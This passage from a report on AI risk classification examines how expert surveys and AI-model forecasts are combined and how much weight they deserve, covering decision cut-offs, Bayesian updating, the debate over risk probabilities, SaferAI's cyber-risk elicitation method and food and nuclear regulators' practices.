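If the experts have all seen the same evidence, the adjustment only makes the combined forecast overconfident. The AI Digest respondents' median forecasts for three events involving OpenAI's ratings were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. With a = 2, these forecasts become 69%, 16% and 78%, and the average Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.29. The proportional effect is much larger for small risks. A 0.3% chance of catastrophe becomes 0.0009%, more than 300 times lower, without any new evidence. Only a long record of similar forecasts would justify adjusting such a number.

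### Asking experts to predict each other's answers

Another method asks each expert what they think and how many of their colleagues will agree. The organisers then choose the answer that is more popular than the experts predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 virologists say that a model can guide a beginner through a procedure, but on average the panel expected only 20 to say so. The organisers would choose yes, even though most of the panel said no. The idea is that the virologists who said yes may have seen a result that most of their colleagues haven't. They know they are in the minority and predict accordingly, while the others underestimate how many will say yes.

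Choosing the answer that is more common than respondents predicted requires no test questions and gives a result at once, which makes the method attractive for events that may never happen. But a minority view can also be more common than predicted because a mistaken rumour has spread further than people realised. The method works only if the people who know more about the model also know more about their colleagues' opinions. In a field divided into camps, people may overestimate how many others share their view.

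### AI models as forecasters

AI models can answer hundreds of questions a day, and surveying them doesn't require recruiting busy virologists. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website that regularly updates forecasts of catastrophes. It uses the four models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO takes the median of their forecasts and weights the models equally.

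The four models' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity is 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Both figures are more than twice the medians of the experts on LEAP. For 2050, the models' forecasts range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12% and the mean of all four is 5.25%. Neither of the middle two can be below 4.5%, so three of the models roughly agree and Opus 5 is much lower.

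The four models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters, because the models come from two companies and have probably learned from many of the same texts, including published estimates of AI risk. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the four together would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters.

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The institute reports that in July a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting test, ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this means the difference was too small to be statistically significant. In late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a public Metaculus contest. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such contests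 closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons.

Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between AI systems and ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far the team of the ten best systems was behind the professionals:

| Season | Points per question behind the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
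| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten still beat every individual AI system. Wilson's results also support choosing forecasters by performance, because a team of all 274 systems finished 12.1 points behind. (If the organisers picked the ten best by their results on the same questions, hindsight explains some of the difference.)

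Earlier claims that models forecast as well as people had weaker support. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a comparison of such studies, describes one in which a model got a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions and a human crowd got 0.0952 (lower is better). The researchers had rescaled the model's probabilities to improve them, but not the crowd's. Without rescaling, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. A model tested on events that have already happened may also find the answers online, a problem that contests about future events avoid.

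Many catastrophe forecasts depend on a condition, such as AI improving quickly, unlike the questions that AI models have been shown to forecast well. For example, AIRO asks its models to assume an unusually high score for the best AI system six months ahead, and their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 then rises by a factor of 1.42. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think that top superforecasters are still better at these questions.

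AI models have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. Alexander writes that this summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026. OpenAI published a solution to one in September, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.90. If people and models both underestimate AI progress, a panel that combines them will too.

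## How much a survey should count in a risk classification

After organisers combine the experts' answers, a formal reviewer still has to turn the result into a decision. Whether a 12% chance that a model is dangerous justifies expensive safeguards depends on how bad it would be to add them needlessly or to wrongly go without them, and on how often similar surveys miss real dangers.

### From a probability to a decision

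A reviewer can go wrong in two ways. Classifying a harmless model as dangerous is a false alarm, and leaving a dangerous model unclassified is a miss. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Classifying the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the model is harmless. Leaving it unclassified has an expected cost of p × M. The reviewer should therefore classify the model as dangerous when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

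p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Other ratios give very different cut-offs:

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Classify as dangerous above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 999 times | 0.1% |

A majority vote suits only the first row. If every member of a panel thinks there is a 30% chance of danger, the panel will vote "not dangerous", even though 30% is three times the 10% cut-off.

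The harm from a false alarm or a miss can change too. Safeguards that hardly bother users make a false alarm less harmful, which lowers the cut-off. Better defences against an attack raise it because they make a miss less harmful. If a miss went from being nine times as bad as a false alarm to four times as bad, the cut-off would double to 20%. Comparing a delayed product with a higher risk of an epidemic is partly a question of values.

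A reviewer can also order another test before deciding. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit, a miss causes a loss of 9, and the probability p that the model is dangerous is 12%. The reviewer should then classify the model, because the expected loss is 0.88 units if they do and 1.08 if they don't. A perfect test would remove the chance of a mistake, so it would be worth up to 0.88 units. If p were 1%, the reviewer should leave the model unclassified, with an expected loss of 0.09 units, and the same test would be worth only about a tenth as much. Tests are most valuable when p is near the cut-off for classifying a model.

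### A survey as one piece of evidence

Reviewers usually know something about a model before they survey anyone, for instance from its test scores. Suppose this leads them to put the chance of danger at 20%. Suppose also that surveys like theirs produce a reassuring majority for 90% of harmless models and for 50% of dangerous ones. (All three numbers are only illustrations.)

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The survey majority would be reassuring for 100 of the dangerous models and 720 of the harmless ones. A model with a reassuring majority therefore has a 100 in 820 chance of being dangerous, or 12.2%, down from 20% but still above the 10% cut-off.

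If most experts judged a model dangerous, the estimated risk would change much more. This would happen for 100 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones, which raises the chance of danger to 56%. In this example, experts rarely worry about harmless models but often overlook dangerous ones, so a majority that sees danger is stronger evidence than a majority that doesn't.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

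| Assumption | Chance of danger after a reassuring majority |
|---|---|
| As above | 12.2% |
| Starting probability of 5% | 2.8% |
| Starting probability of 50% | 36% |
| Surveys reassure in 20% of dangerous cases | 5.3% |
| Surveys reassure in 80% of dangerous cases | 18% |

To bring a 20% starting probability below the 10% cut-off, the surveys would have to give false reassurance in fewer than 40% of dangerous cases. Nobody appears to have measured that rate for any survey on dangerous AI capabilities. Measuring it would require many cases, as the FDA's record shows. Data on 215 new drugs showed that the FDA's committees had voted for 94% of those it approved within a year and 28% of those it didn't.

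A second reassuring survey would lower the probability from 12.2% to 7.2% if it were independent of the first, but it might add nothing if the same people answered from the same evidence. Reviewers who started at 20% because of a test result would count that result twice if they lowered the number because experts who read it found it reassuring. The specialists OpenAI surveyed about ChatGPT agent had used the model for hours, so their answers added some new evidence.

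### The case against risk probabilities

These calculations need a starting probability, and some researchers think nobody has a usable one for the worst AI risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. They can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or derive the probability from a trusted model of how the world works. The third way is to rely on their own judgement. Estimates of asteroid risk combine the first two, because researchers can work out from thousands of small impacts how often large ones should happen. Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent and no such model, so forecasters have only their judgement.

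Those judgements vary widely. In the 2022 existential risk tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that uses a probability to justify restricting people has to be able to explain that probability to them, and that saying experts guessed it is a poor explanation.

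In their view, a good track record doesn't help show that a forecaster's estimates of tiny risks are accurate, because scoring hardly penalizes people who exaggerate such risks. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably that the first is better.

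That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 80,000 would be enough, and only the 800 or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. Gross exaggeration could be detected with even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of the events happens. So exaggerated tail risks can be detected when there are hundreds of comparable events to score. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for AI catastrophes for the simpler reason that there are no comparable events to score.

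Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using forecasts of existential risk in public policy applies much less to most risk classifications. They accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions, and they see a role for forecasts of milestones such as test scores. Whether a model helps a novice grow a virus is closer to a milestone than to extinction, because an experiment can test it. They advised trusting forecasting specialists over AI experts, but the experts in the tournament turned out to be better at predicting AI progress.

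Their later work focuses more on what to do without a reliable number. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) treats reducing uncertainty and building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, as policy goals. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also published by the Institute, discusses ways to improve resilience without restricting what companies can release, and why governments have been reluctant to pay for them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence. They also plan frequent tests of AI on long, open-ended tasks to get early warning of its effects. Resilience reduces the harm from a danger that forecasters miss, so it makes sense whether the probability is 0.25% or 12%. But someone still has to decide how much to spend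 on it, and whether a particular model needs safeguards in the meantime.

### The case for writing a number down

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reply in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that this principle, applied consistently, would invalidate a large share of existing laws. The reply also rejects waiting to act on a catastrophic risk until someone has precisely quantified it.

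The rule for weighing misses against false alarms supports this reply. A reviewer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and leaves a model unclassified, is acting as if the chance of danger were below 10%. A reviewer who refuses to state a number still makes this judgement, but hides it from anyone who might want to challenge it. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgement of this kind when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

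Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give the example of a forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold. If damage stays flat, people will know something was wrong with the forecast. A forecast that AI will increase damage "significantly" could be defended after almost any outcome.

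Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest answer is that people trust a number more than the guess behind it. Publishing the range and the reasons along with the number reduces that danger. The range may also show that the exact number doesn't matter. If the experts' estimates run from 12% to 60% and the cut-off is 10%, they all lead to the same decision. If they run from 2% to 30%, they fall on both sides of the cut-off, so the panel hasn't settled the question, and reporting only the average would hide this.

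### From test scores to estimates of harm

Some researchers take a position between these two and want experts mainly to interpret tests. A score on a hacking test doesn't show how much damage criminals would do with the model. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has asked cybersecurity specialists to relate test scores to likely damage.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one step of a hypothetical attack, in which a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at this step at 25% without AI. The experts saw five hacking tasks from Cybench that had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each task, they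 estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven finished. They then excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts estimated the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The experts had worked in two groups. One thought that solving such tasks would be a major advantage for criminals with limited skills, while the other thought that real malware development was too messy for these neat puzzles to show much. On the second-easiest task, final estimates ranged from 35% to 45% in one group and from 27% to 28% in the other. More Cybench scores would not have resolved this, because the groups disagreed about how to interpret the scores. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that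 are closer to real use, such as uplift studies, and hope that risk estimates will eventually depend less on expert opinion.

The full method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack.
2. Break each one down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does.
3. Estimate each part without AI, using past incidents and other data.
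4. Choose tests whose scores say something about those parts.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if a model could solve harder and harder test tasks.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiply them, to get a distribution of yearly damage.

The researchers tested whether reviewers were paying attention at the third step by giving one expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This was a sensible check, but it tested only one person.

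In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They approached 43 experts for a modified Delphi study, and nine took part. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, but each expert still had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds.

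The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers, and more as the test tasks got harder. Some gave wide ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others hardly did. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently ignored.

Errors also multiply. If an expert overestimates each of the four parts of a scenario by 50%, their estimate of total damage will be about five times too high.

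To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, the estimated risk fell, partly because the model gave narrower ranges than the original data justified. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

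A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about the method, suspects that it would be more accurate to describe the model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will do. This seems most plausible when experts know much more about a model than its test scores. SaferAI's researchers accept part of the point, since a detailed scenario can leave out routes that an expert would allow for in a single overall estimate. But a single estimate doesn't show whether two experts disagree about the number of criminals or about what the AI can do. An organiser could compare the approaches by having each half of a panel use one of them, then checking both sets of estimates against a year of recorded losses.

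### How food and nuclear regulators consult experts

Older fields have official rules for consulting experts. In its 2014 guidance, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the EU, recommends saving formal surveys for the quantities that matter most to a conclusion and that the available data can't settle. Each question should be about something with a true value, even if nobody can measure it in practice. Experts should all receive the same summary of the evidence and training in how to state probabilities.

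EFSA also has one group define the problem, another choose the experts and the method, and a third question the experts. This makes it harder for people who want a particular answer to shape the survey. The guidance offers three methods: a Delphi study, Cooke's performance weighting and the Sheffield method. In the Sheffield method, experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing them.

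By contrast, Anthropic, the company under review, handled every stage of its survey about Claude Opus 4.6 itself. SaferAI's studies, which included practice exercises, individual ranges and a discussion between rounds, are closer to EFSA's approach.

EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty also defines words as probability ranges. "Unlikely" means a 10–33% chance, and "very unlikely" means 5–10%. A reviewer with a 10% cut-off should therefore classify a model as dangerous even if the experts think danger is "unlikely" in EFSA's sense.

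The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on earthquake hazards has four levels of study, ranging from a small team that reviews the literature to a large panel with several workshops and continuous peer review. The choice depends partly on how much is at stake and how controversial the science is. At every level, the aim is to represent the full range of views the evidence can support, without forcing the experts to agree. A company could likewise match the effort to the stakes, polling a few colleagues about a minor update and commissioning a full outside study when a model approaches a capability threshold.

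### What a survey should report before each use

A survey that is too weak to rule out a danger may still be a good reason to run a test. The table lists the minimum requirements for a survey in each of four uses, from least to most demanding. Each row adds to the requirements in the rows above it.

| Use | What the survey should report |
|---|---|
| Prompting further tests | Exact questions, how organisers found the respondents, how many replied, and every worrying answer with its reasons |
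| Judging severity where no test exists | Definition of harm, deadline and assumed safeguards; each expert's estimate and range; both mean and median |
| Setting a threshold | Risk without AI, the costs assigned to each mistake and who chose them, and how other reasonable answers would move the threshold |
| Ruling a danger out | Probabilities that can go below 1%, respondents' access to the model and stake in the result, a pass mark set in advance, answers before and after any follow-up, and how often similar surveys have missed real dangers |

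For the first use, even one expert's specific concern may be enough if the test is cheap. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* includes a small 2025 survey of experts and forecasters about worms, programs that spread from computer to computer, that destroy data. When respondents assumed that AI able to help build such worms was widely available, their median probability of an attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. GovAI concludes that AI companies should test for this ability. That seems a fair use of a small survey, since a false alarm would waste only the cost of the test.

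The same survey's median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. But respondents disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so a company couldn't choose its safeguards from the damage estimate alone.

Thresholds depend on society's tolerance for harm as well as on facts. American aviation rules require that failures bad enough to prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A survey can help estimate whether an aircraft or an AI model meets such a limit, but experts' knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide what the limit should be. Readers can also mistake a number chosen for convenience for a limit. Saeri and colleagues used a 10% chance of catastrophe only to compare risks, and they warn that small changes to their definitions could move a risk from one side of 10% to the other.

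Risk limits expressed in money require a good estimate of the harm that would occur without the AI system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the modelled harm from an AI system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview with a legal benchmark of $1 billion a year. It uses three assumptions about this baseline, ranging from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI would have to increase harm by 1% to reach the benchmark under the lowest assumption, but by only 0.1% under the highest. Few surveys are precise enough to distinguish such small increases from zero.

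Ruling out a danger is the hardest use of a survey, and METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey mostly concern details in the last row of the table. In the earlier illustration, a survey could lower the chance of danger from 20% to 1% only if it gave false reassurance in no more than 3.6% of dangerous cases. To show that with 95% confidence, experts would have to assess about 80 dangerous models and raise the alarm about every one. Until experts have a record like that, a reassuring survey can support a reassuring test but can't replace it.
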